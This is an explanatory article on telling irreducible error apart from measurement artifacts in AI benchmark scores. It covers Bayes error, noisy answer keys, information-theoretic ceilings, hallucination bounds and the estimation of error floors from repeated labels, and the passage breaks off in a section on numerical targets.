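# Irreducible error or measurement artifact: how to interpret a persistent error in model evaluations

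## What an error floor is and what can be mistaken for one

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an answer key. On many benchmarks, the scores of successive models climb quickly, slow down and then stop a few points short of 100%. An error floor is an error rate that no model gets below on a given task as measured, and the matching highest score is the score ceiling. Observing an error floor does not establish its cause. The error may be irreducible, meaning that no model could remove it as long as the inputs, target, data source and scoring method stay fixed. It may instead be a measurement artifact, which comes from the labels, grader, prompt, software or sampling and not from the model or the task. Or the models may just not be good enough yet.

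GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a current example. Experts with PhDs score 65% on it. On September 1, a model from February 2026 still led the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. It scored 95.45%, and the next two models scored 95.20% and 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. GPT-6 Astra leads the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, another testing company, with 96.3%. One question is worth about half a point, so each of these models misses between seven and eleven questions.

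### Seven explanations for the last few errors

Any of these could account for errors that persist at the top of a benchmark:

- The outcome may be random. Nothing a model could read beforehand settles whether a particular atom will decay in the next minute. GPQA's questions have settled answers, so this explanation does not apply there.
- The input may lack something the answer depends on, as when a scan is too faint to read.
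- The answer key may be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had contained mistakes.
- The grader may be faulty, or the harness, which is the software around a model in a test: prompts, tools, time and token limits, answer extraction. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe an automatic grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of the standard test for sorting scanned pages by document type, report a model that scored 88.7% when one program extracted the text from the scans. Its developers had reported 95.3% for the same model with another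 program.
- Sampling noise may hide the differences. A model that would get 96% of an endless supply of GPQA-like questions right would land within about 2.7 points of that figure on 19 out of 20 sets of 198 questions. The gaps among the leaders are all smaller than this.
- There may have been too little data to learn the rule, although a rule exists.
- The model may be weak, and a better one would get the answer.

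A random outcome or missing information can make an error irreducible. Wrong keys, faulty graders, faulty harnesses and sampling noise are measurement artifacts. Too little data and a weak model are ordinary shortcomings that may go away with time. A single error rate combines all of these. When Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 152 apparent errors on three physics benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the physicists blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of them and the model for four. The audit included only questions on which the original grading had failed every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, so these proportions are weak evidence about errors in general.

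Rerunning a test helps with only some measurement errors. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, use the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong. Similarly, a wrong answer key makes every good model lose the same points on every run. A stable floor is therefore not evidence of a real limit.

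### The lowest error any model could reach

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach when it sees only the given inputs. With two classes, let p be the probability that an item with a certain input belongs to the first class. The best possible classifier picks the more likely class for that input and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

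Suppose a spam filter sees only the subject line of a message, and only three subject lines exist:

| Subject line | Share of mail | Probability of spam (p) | min(p, 1 − p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have won | 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Minutes of the meeting | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Your invoice | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8% |

The best possible filter blocks the prize messages and the invoices, lets the meeting minutes through, and is wrong about 12% of messages, which is the Bayes error. Invoices are a fifth of the mail but account for two thirds of this floor. A bigger model would not help, because real and fake invoices look identical to it.

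The formula doesn't include a classifier, so anyone who has the probabilities can compute the Bayes error by averaging, without training a model. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this fact. Outside of invented examples, nobody has the probabilities, so researchers must estimate them, for instance from several people's labels for the same item.

### Noise in the training labels

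Label noise means wrong or random entries in the answer key or the training labels. The two kinds have very different consequences, and noise in the training labels is often less serious.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed why. They imagined a teacher who labels examples as positive or negative and, independently for each example, gives the wrong label with some probability n below one half. A rule that is wrong on a share d of examples disagrees with the teacher when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of d(1 − n) + (1 − d)n. The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate n, while every other rule disagrees more often. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore find one close to the truth if it has enough examples. The noise raises the number of examples it needs, and in general the search for that rule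 can be computationally intractable, but the noise itself does not impose an error floor.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, extended the point to training labels whose chance of being wrong varies with the item and its true class. They gave conditions under which a classifier trained on such labels still converges to the best possible error on clean test data. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, observed that labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, including filters trained on those same labels. They considered such labels acceptable for training but a problem as the standard for scoring. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, surveys research on noisy training labels and notes that it has mostly kept a clean test set for this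 reason.

### Noise in the answer key

Angluin and Laird's expression also gives the effect of a noisy answer key on a test score. Let e be a model's true error rate on a test with two possible answers, and let n be the rate at which entries in the key are flipped at random. The test marks the model wrong when exactly one of the two, model or key, is wrong. The measured error is

e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n = e + n − 2en.

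If a model's true error is 4% and 6% of the key's entries are flipped, the measured error is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.0048, or about 9.5%. A perfect model would still have a measured error of 6%. With this key, each one-point drop in true error lowers the measured error by only 0.88 points.

Solving the formula for the true error gives (measured error − n)/(1 − 2n), but this requires an accurate value of n. Someone who measured 9.5% and believed that 3% of the key's entries were wrong would estimate the model's true error as 6.9% instead of 4%.

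The formula also needs the flips to be independent of the model's mistakes. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, made the same assumption to work out how many noisily labelled test items are worth one clean item, then derived bounds on the true error for when it fails. The formula can be written as e + n − 2b, where b is the share of items on which model and key are both wrong. Independence makes b equal to en, which is tiny, but without it b can be anything from zero up to the smaller of e and n. With the same 4% and 6%, the measured error could then be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A model that made exactly the key's mistakes and no others would have a true error of 6% and a measured error of zero.

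Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, a document classification test, and found wrong labels on about 10.5%. A model that always gave the right category should therefore score around 90%. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

A model can learn to reproduce wrong labels partly because the labelling mistakes follow a pattern. Of the pages labelled as letters that the reviewers moved to a new category, 84% were memos. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and most of them carry a stamped identification number whose value happens to correlate with the category in the dataset. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers relabelled, LayoutLMv3, one of the strongest models on the test, gave the old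 label 75.8% of the time and the new label 15.7% of the time. When Larson and Leach erased the stamped numbers, models that work from the page image lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on the pages with unusable or doubtful labels and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest, which shows that the models had learned to use the numbers mainly to predict the annotators' labels.

A model can also have seen the test's answers, which is known as contamination. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a reward model, which scores other models' answers, that agreed with wrong entries in the key 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Either contamination or tuning the model too closely to the benchmark could explain this. Models don't always agree with a key's errors in this way. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports on a test in which models pick the dictionary meaning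 of a word in a sentence. After experts corrected the labels of 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 of those items and lost five, whereas a model that had memorised the old key would have lost more than it gained.

### Irreducible, given what?

Researchers often make a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to randomness in the outcome given the inputs, and epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to lack of knowledge about what produces the outcomes. Suppose 60% of invoices are fake. A spam filter with an accurate estimate of that rate still has aleatoric uncertainty about the next invoice. A filter that has processed only two invoices also has epistemic uncertainty about the rate. Researchers dispute how cleanly the two can be separated, partly because the split depends on which inputs are given.

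A model told only that someone is about to toss a fair coin will be wrong half the time, whatever its size and training. Suppose it also had a high-speed film of the first moments of the toss, detailed enough to work out the coin's speed, spin and height above the table. Because the coin obeys ordinary mechanics, a good enough model could then predict how it lands, and the error could fall close to zero. The 50% error is irreducible only for a model without the film, and the claim that it is irreducible is incomplete unless it includes that condition.

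Whether an error is irreducible depends just as much on the target. In the example of the noisy key, the 6% is irreducible if the task is to predict the entry in the key, since nobody can foresee a random flip. If the task is to give the true answer, the same 6% is a measurement artifact that a corrected key would remove. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) works out how label flips change the Bayes error. For random flips between two classes, the change follows the formula above, so the spam filter's 12% becomes 16.6% if 6% of the labels are flipped. For flips that depend on the class, the paper can often give only a range for the Bayes error. For one set of human-made labels covering 100 kinds of image, the lower end of that range is at most 8% and the upper end is at least 85%.

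The floor also depends on where the data comes from. If invoices grew from 20% to 50% of the mail, with prizes at 30% and minutes at 20%, the filter's Bayes error would rise from 12% to 22.6%, although no single message would be harder to judge. Changing the scoring rule can also move the floor, even with the same questions and model. On a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a test of difficult photographs, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0% by also accepting the category that two automated judges had agreed on for images they flagged as mislabeled.

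### The cost of each mistake

Someone who mistakes an artifact for a limit will underestimate what models can do. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after expert review. Some of that rise comes from the procedure, because the auditors examined questions that the model had failed and dropped the flawed ones, which left 116 of the original 202. But on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they repaired the questions and kept 49 of 50, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Such errors matter more in tests for dangerous abilities than on a physics leaderboard, because a broken grader that lowers the score could lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards than its real ability calls for.

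The opposite mistake is to take a limit for an artifact and keep trying to lower the error. Once a model has reached the best error that the inputs and labels allow, its score can improve only by fitting the noise, and the benchmark counts this as a gain like any other. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) recommends the Bayes error as a check, because a score that approaches or passes the best achievable one may mean that the model trained on the test set. Fitting the noise also doesn't help on other data. When Larson and Leach retrained seven image models on corrected labels, the models gained at most 4 points on RVL-CDIP's own test pages but between 10.0 and 15.7 points on documents from other sources.

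## Limits that theory can prove

A lower bound on error is a proof that every model of a certain kind will have at least a certain error rate on a certain kind of task. The spam filter's Bayes error of 12% is a small example. It holds for every filter anyone could build, whereas an experiment covers only the models tested. But the proof assumes that the filter sees only the subject line, the three probabilities are right and the mix of mail stays the same. If any of these assumptions is false, the bound may still be correct, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

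### A ceiling set by the input

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a bound for any task in which a model reads an input and produces text. Call the input X and the correct output Y. Before anyone reads the input there is some uncertainty about the output, which information theory measures in bits as the entropy H(Y). Eight equally likely outputs amount to 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the input. The difference, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the mutual information, which is how much of the uncertainty the input removes. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

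R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

This is 1 if the input settles the output completely and 0 if the input is irrelevant to it.

The proof follows the information through the model. The model turns X into an internal representation T, and then turns T into its own output Ŷ. Since it sees only X, T can be related to Y only through X. There are two ways to add up the information that X and T together carry about Y, and they must agree:

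I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The second term on the left is zero, because T adds no information about Y once X is known. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y), a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. The same argument shows that Ŷ carries no more information about Y than T does, and that anything a grader extracts from Ŷ, such as a letter from A to D, carries no more than Ŷ. Dividing by H(Y) shows that no model's output can carry more than a share R* of the information about the correct output. The argument doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so a bigger model has the same ceiling.

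Suppose a model has to predict which of eight dishes a customer will order. Four are lunch dishes and four are dinner dishes, and two in each group are vegetarian. Half of the customers are vegetarians, the other half always order meat, and all eight dishes are ordered equally often.

| What the model reads | Dishes still possible | Uncertainty removed | R* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
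| Nothing | 8 | 0 of 3 bits | 0 | 12.5% |
| It is lunchtime | 4 | 1 of 3 bits | 1/3 | 25% |
| It is lunchtime and the customer is a vegetarian | 2 | 2 of 3 bits | 2/3 | 50% |

Adding one missing fact, the customer's diet, doubles the ceiling. The choice between the last two dishes depends on the customer's mood, which no database contains.

Majumdar splits the gap below 1 in the same way. One part, δr, comes from existing information that someone could give the model, and the other, δu, comes from matters of taste or judgment that have no fixed value. For the model given only the fact that it is lunchtime, each part is 1/3. He proves that search tools, worked examples in the prompt and other added context can raise the ceiling by at most δr. The split assumes that the input and the context together fix the output. No context would help predict a truly random outcome, so it would also have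 to count towards δu, although Majumdar describes that part as subjective.

This gives him three classes of task. In fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic and formal proofs, the input settles the output and both parts of the gap are zero. In ideally verifiable tasks, such as medical diagnosis where more tests can help or coding from an ambiguous specification, the full relevant context would settle the output, but the model lacks some of it. In unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing, δu is above zero, so a gap remains however much context the model gets.

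Code also shows that R* depends on how Y is defined. Many different programs can satisfy the same specification. If Y is the exact text of one reference program, the specification doesn't fully determine Y, so R* is below 1 even though a model could still get every task right. Majumdar treats all programs that pass the tests as the same output, which brings R* back to 1. A ceiling below 1 may therefore only mean that the target was defined too narrowly.

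The ceiling is also not a score. A model that answered "no" whenever the truth was "yes", and the reverse, would carry all the information about the answer and get every question wrong. To get from R* to an error rate, Majumdar proves that the failure rate is at least

(H(Y) − log₂(2N)) / B − R*,

where B is the number of bits in the output and N is the largest number of different reference answers that one output could match. For a question with four equally likely options, H(Y) and B are both 2 and N is 1, so the failure rate is at least 1/2 − R*. If the input is useless, this gives 50%, although a guesser would really fail 75% of the time. If R* is 1/2 or more, the formula gives no limit at all. For yes-or-no questions it never gives one.

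The ceiling also does not depend on whether a model has had any chance to learn the answer. Majumdar puts factual questions in the second class, which is right if the wording leaves the answer open, as in "Who is the prime minister?" with no country or date. But if a question has one settled answer, H(Y|X) is zero and the ceiling is 1, however obscure the fact is. For example, a person's name settles their birthday, but nobody can work out the date from the name.

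### Facts that appear once in the training data

Researchers call plausible but false statements by language models hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often some models produce them. Their premises are:

- The facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true.
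- The training documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change. They contain no errors and at most one such fact each.
- There are far more possible false statements than true ones.
- The model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here, the statements that the model produces with a certain probability must appear in the source with that probability on average.

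Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then predicts that about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be ones the training data didn't contain. A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as the source does. Almost all the possible unseen statements are false, and the training data doesn't show which are true, so about 20% of the birthday statements the model produces will be false. The exact bound is 20% minus three corrections, one for imperfect calibration, one for the ratio of true to false statements and one that shrinks as the training data grows.

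Here, a fact is anything the source can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one (*Innovation*, 2026).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived the bound from a more general one that also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. They start from a classification test. Half of its items are valid statements, sampled as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the classifier is wrong on a share m of the items and there are V valid statements, then

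rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training text gives them.

2m is the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of all errors. The model's total probability for statements below the threshold is within δ of the share of valid text rejected. Each of these statements has a probability of at most 1/E, so the V valid statements can account for at most V/E of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

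For birthdays, the general bound becomes s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ with 99% probability, where s is the share of the N training examples whose birthday appears only once. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error floor is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated method exists whose error is no more than about s, so nobody can prove a much higher floor from these premises.

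The bound doesn't cover all model errors. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in its training data, as they think most references to published articles do. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, contrasts spelling errors, which disappear as models grow, with errors about a pet's birthday, which can't be predicted from patterns.

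### Why a model that can abstain escapes the bound

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and neither would a program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else. These programs don't contradict the theorem, which only limits models that predict text well, because they aren't calibrated. Suppose the training text gives a date after 90% of birthday questions and "I don't know" after the other 10%. A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 where the training text gives it 0.1, so δ is 0.9 and the lower bound falls below zero.

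Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions. Developers then train these base models further with other goals, and this later training need not preserve calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training and less well calibrated after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models".

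Abstaining prevents false statements but doesn't remove the error floor on most benchmarks. If 20% of the questions on a test without search tools ask for birthdays that aren't in the training data, a model that knows everything else and abstains on these makes no false statements and scores 80%. A model that guesses instead gains about 0.05 percentage points on average and gives false answers to almost 20% of the questions. Either way, the score stays at about 80% unless the model gets a search tool or more training data, but a ranking by accuracy puts the guessing model first. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They propose telling the model the penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the expected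 score only when the model is more than 90% confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) again argues against accuracy-only scoring.

A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but it then answers fewer questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this trade-off as a problem in the theory of computation.

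### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue much more broadly that no language model can be free of hallucinations, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They number the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

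This proof shows that for any list of models, there is some set of correct answers that none of them matches. Its weakness is that it doesn't show that the actual answers to the questions people ask are such a set. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. That would be a good argument about a model that had to solve every computable problem, but no benchmark requires this. They also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers a question outside its training data doesn't hallucinate, and the theorem doesn't apply to models that get outside help, for instance from a database.

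A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never make an error. Suppose that question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that fails on every question from number 21 onwards makes, on average, fewer than one error per million questions asked. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. With enough correct training data from the same source as the questions, a model can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, even though it still fails on infinitely many inputs.

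Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't offer a practical method either. It uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs, and the data the program needs grows exponentially with question length. They aim to show that the argument from Cantor can't explain the errors that users see, and I think the proof succeeds.

### Answers that are too hard to compute

The ceiling R* measures what the input determines, which can be far more than any real computer could work out from it. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a small random number, the seed, into a long string of bits that looks random, though the seed determines every bit. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, someone with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the one that matches the first thousand bits, and predict the rest without error. A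 machine that tested a trillion seeds per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

So the Bayes error for predicting the next bit is practically zero, while any model that anyone could run would be wrong about half the time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of information around this gap. It limits the observer's computing power and divides what is in the data into time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that observer, and epiplexity, the structure that the observer can learn. The same data can be random for one observer and predictable for another that has more computing power or has the seed.

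A claim that an error is irreducible therefore has to specify which models it covers. The error in the pseudorandom example is reducible if every possible model counts, but it may be irreducible for models that finish in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved this. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. As Finzi and colleagues note, the existence of such generators is a conjecture. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open problem.

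### Proved limits and believed limits

Xu and colleagues list tasks on which they expect hallucinations, and the list mixes proven limits with ones that depend on an unproven assumption. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, because there are 2ⁿ strings, so no model that runs in polynomial time can do it once n is large enough. For another task, deciding whether some set of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula, they need to assume that P ≠ NP. Most experts believe this, but a polynomial-time algorithm for the task would refute it.

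Beliefs of this sort sometimes turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps, as the school method does, but in 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster way. Researchers later thought that n log n steps was the minimum, both for multiplication and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-found algorithms that do both in slightly fewer steps (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026).

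### From a theorem to a benchmark

Calculating R* for a real benchmark requires the probability of every correct output for every input. Majumdar acknowledges that the ceiling isn't directly observable and that estimating it from a limited sample is an open problem. He points to benchmarks whose top scores have stopped rising, but this evidence is an inference and not part of the proof. Calculating the bound on hallucinations requires a measure of calibration and the share of facts that appear once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala warn that calibration may be intractable to measure in ordinary language because there are exponentially many ways to state any fact.

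The premises are as hard to check as the numbers. Real training data contains errors and duplicates, and the world changes. Kalai and Vempala argue that they deliberately chose an ideal setting, so real conditions should only make hallucinations more common. This is plausible for errors in the data, but the argument doesn't cover the calibration premise, since nearly all the models at the top of leaderboards have gone through post-training that weakens calibration.

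None of these theorems implies that a model must miss any questions on GPQA Diamond, where the best models still miss seven to eleven. Its questions have settled answers, so R* is 1. They mostly require reasoning about science, while the hallucination bound is about arbitrary facts that nobody could work out. The leading models also aren't base models.

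## Estimating the lowest possible error from repeated labels and measurements

We can estimate the probabilities that the Bayes error depends on by repeating labels or measurements. If several people label the same item, or several laboratories measure the same quantity, the spread of their results shows roughly how much error a perfect model would still make, without anyone having to build one.

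### Averaging the smaller probability

A soft label is a probability for each answer, such as the share of annotators who chose it. With two classes, let c be the probability that an item belongs to the first one. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues estimate the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, by averaging min(c, 1 − c) over the items. Soft labels of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimate is 17.5%.

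This is the same calculation as in the spam filter example, but with a sample of messages instead of a full list of subject lines. It uses only the labels, so a hospital could estimate the lowest possible error for a diagnosis from its doctors' probabilities without releasing patient records. With 10,000 items and exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

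Exact soft labels are hard to obtain, so the usual substitute is a vote share, which is noisy. For example, an item with c = 0.6 and three voters gets a unanimous vote 28% of the time and then contributes nothing to the estimated floor. Otherwise the vote splits two to one and the item contributes 1/3. The average contribution is 0.24, when it should be 0.4. With 50 voters the average would be about 0.395, and with a single voter per item the estimated floor is always zero. The estimate is biased downwards because taking the smaller share tends to pick the side that noise has lowered.

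To correct this, Ishida and colleagues use a sign label, which records the class that is truly more likely for each item. If that is the first class, the item contributes 1 − u, where u is the noisy soft label, even when u is below one half. In the example, the possible contributions are now 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 0.4. But a full set of correct sign labels is the same as the best possible classifier's answers, which researchers don't have.

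Without sign labels, the possible size of the bias matters. For 10,000 images with 50 votes each, the original paper could only prove that the bias was below 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error for two classes never exceeds 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, lowered this bound to 0.00276. Most of the bias comes from items with class probabilities near 50–50, and a dataset on which some model already has a very low error can't contain many of those. But the 0.00276 bound assumes that the voters and the answer key follow the same labelling process, and on the best-known image test they did not.

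### A model below the floor

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10H adds labels from about 50 people for each of its 10,000 test images. Ishida and colleagues merged the categories into two in four different ways, such as animals versus artifacts. In all four, a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, had an error below the estimated minimum.

They first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set, so they tested it on a version without images duplicated from the training set, and then on a fresh set of similar photographs. The model's error rose, especially on the fresh photographs, but stayed below the estimated floor. The better explanation is that the two sets of labels were collected differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for each category name, shrunk the pictures, and asked people only to remove the wrong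 ones. The CIFAR-10H voters had to choose among ten categories from the shrunken picture alone. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more, and the estimated floor came out too high for the original labels.

When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from the votes, the transformer's error was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. They concluded that the transformer had reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H or was about to. But when the test labels come from the same votes as the estimate, no model can average a lower error than the estimate, and a model that always gives the majority's answer will match it on average. The result therefore shows only that the transformer nearly always gave the majority's answer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the same procedure gave a simpler model an error of 3.85%, against an estimated Bayes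 error of 3.48%.

### Distorted soft labels

Adding votes doesn't correct a bias that the voters share. In simulations by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, adding votes made the uncorrected estimate of the lowest possible error worse, because the vote shares converged to the wrong values. A doctor's or language model's stated confidence can be biased in the same way.

Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which needs one ordinary label per item from the process whose floor is in question. The procedure is:

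1. Sort the items by their soft labels.
2. Find the sequence of new probabilities that never decreases along this order and fits the ordinary labels best, by squared error.
3. Average min(c, 1 − c) over the new probabilities.

Suppose 100 pictures all have a soft label of 0.6 for "animal", but 99 of them are animals in the original key. If the neighbouring groups don't require an adjustment, the new probability is 0.99, and each picture's contribution to the estimated lowest error drops from 0.4 to 0.01.

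The guarantee holds if the distorted labels still rank the items correctly, so that a higher true probability always means a higher soft label. The estimation error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items. Random noise on top of the distortion adds further error. These results are for two classes. The ranking condition is a strong assumption for CIFAR-10, because shrinking photographs of two cats that were both obvious at full size may make one unrecognizable and leave the other clear.

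Calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the lowest possible error. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. A method that gives every item a probability of 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated, since half the items are in each class, but the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is 50%.

On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and simulated data, the raw soft labels gave estimates of the lowest possible error that were much too high, and calibration brought them down to plausible levels. However, one calibration method, which sorted the items into 25 bins, put the estimate for Fashion-MNIST well above the error of an ordinary model.

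Since the true floor is unknown on real data, *Practical estimation* compares the methods with a test, FeeBee. The test replaces a known share of the labels with random ones and checks whether each method's estimate rises as the formula for random flips predicts. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the six datasets. An estimator could pass this test and still be wrong about the floor for the original labels, but one that fails it is unreliable.

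*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the approach to scores for tests in which one class is much more common than the other. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is wrong only 1% of the time but detects none of the patients who have it. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by averaging the error rates of the two classes. Its lowest possible value is the average over all items of ½ min(c/θ, (1 − c)/(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of items in the first class. For the four soft labels above, θ is 0.675 and the lowest possible balanced error rate is 18.7%.

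### Synthetic images with a known floor

An older approach is to generate data from known probabilities. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* with normalizing flows, models that turn random numbers into images through reversible steps. Each category of image starts from its own distribution of random numbers. Reversible steps don't change the Bayes error, which is the lowest possible error. The images therefore have the same Bayes error as the random numbers, and a computer can calculate it. The task gets harder as the distributions overlap more. Strong image models came close to the Bayes error on the easy versions but had errors well above it on the hard ones.

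Theisen and colleagues also offered their figures as estimates for the real datasets, but the estimates were poor. They estimated the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 at 2.46%, when the best model already had an error of 0.3%. On six of their eleven datasets, the best published error was below the estimate. They acknowledged that they had no obvious way to tell how close a flow's Bayes error was to the real dataset's.

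The idea has held up better as a way to study models under controlled conditions. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, used newer flows to make synthetic animal faces with a Bayes error of 0.23% and small pictures in the style of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a Bayes error of 4.03%. Five kinds of classifier trained on 50,000 synthetic faces got between 97.0% and 98.0% right. The highest possible accuracy was 99.77%, although the scores alone might have suggested a ceiling of 98%. Khorasani and colleagues report that longer training closes the gap.

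They also measured how far each classifier's probabilities were from the true ones, which ordinary test scores don't measure. For one network, this avoidable part of the log-loss (the average penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer) fell from 0.160 to 0.026 as the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 faces, but it was still about twice the unavoidable part, 0.012. A vision transformer barely improved, from 0.131 to 0.117. These figures are exact only for the synthetic pictures, and the unavoidable part may be higher or lower for real photographs.

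### Two rules for numerical targets

Many models predict a number instead of a class, such as a temperature or a concentration. Suppose each measurement M is a true value T plus a random error, and the errors are all of similar size and unrelated to T or to each other. Two measurements of the same thing then have only T in common, so their correlation is

r = Var(T) / Var(M).

A perfect predictor gives T itself. Its correlation with a single measurement is

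Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(M)) = SD(T) / SD(M) = √r.

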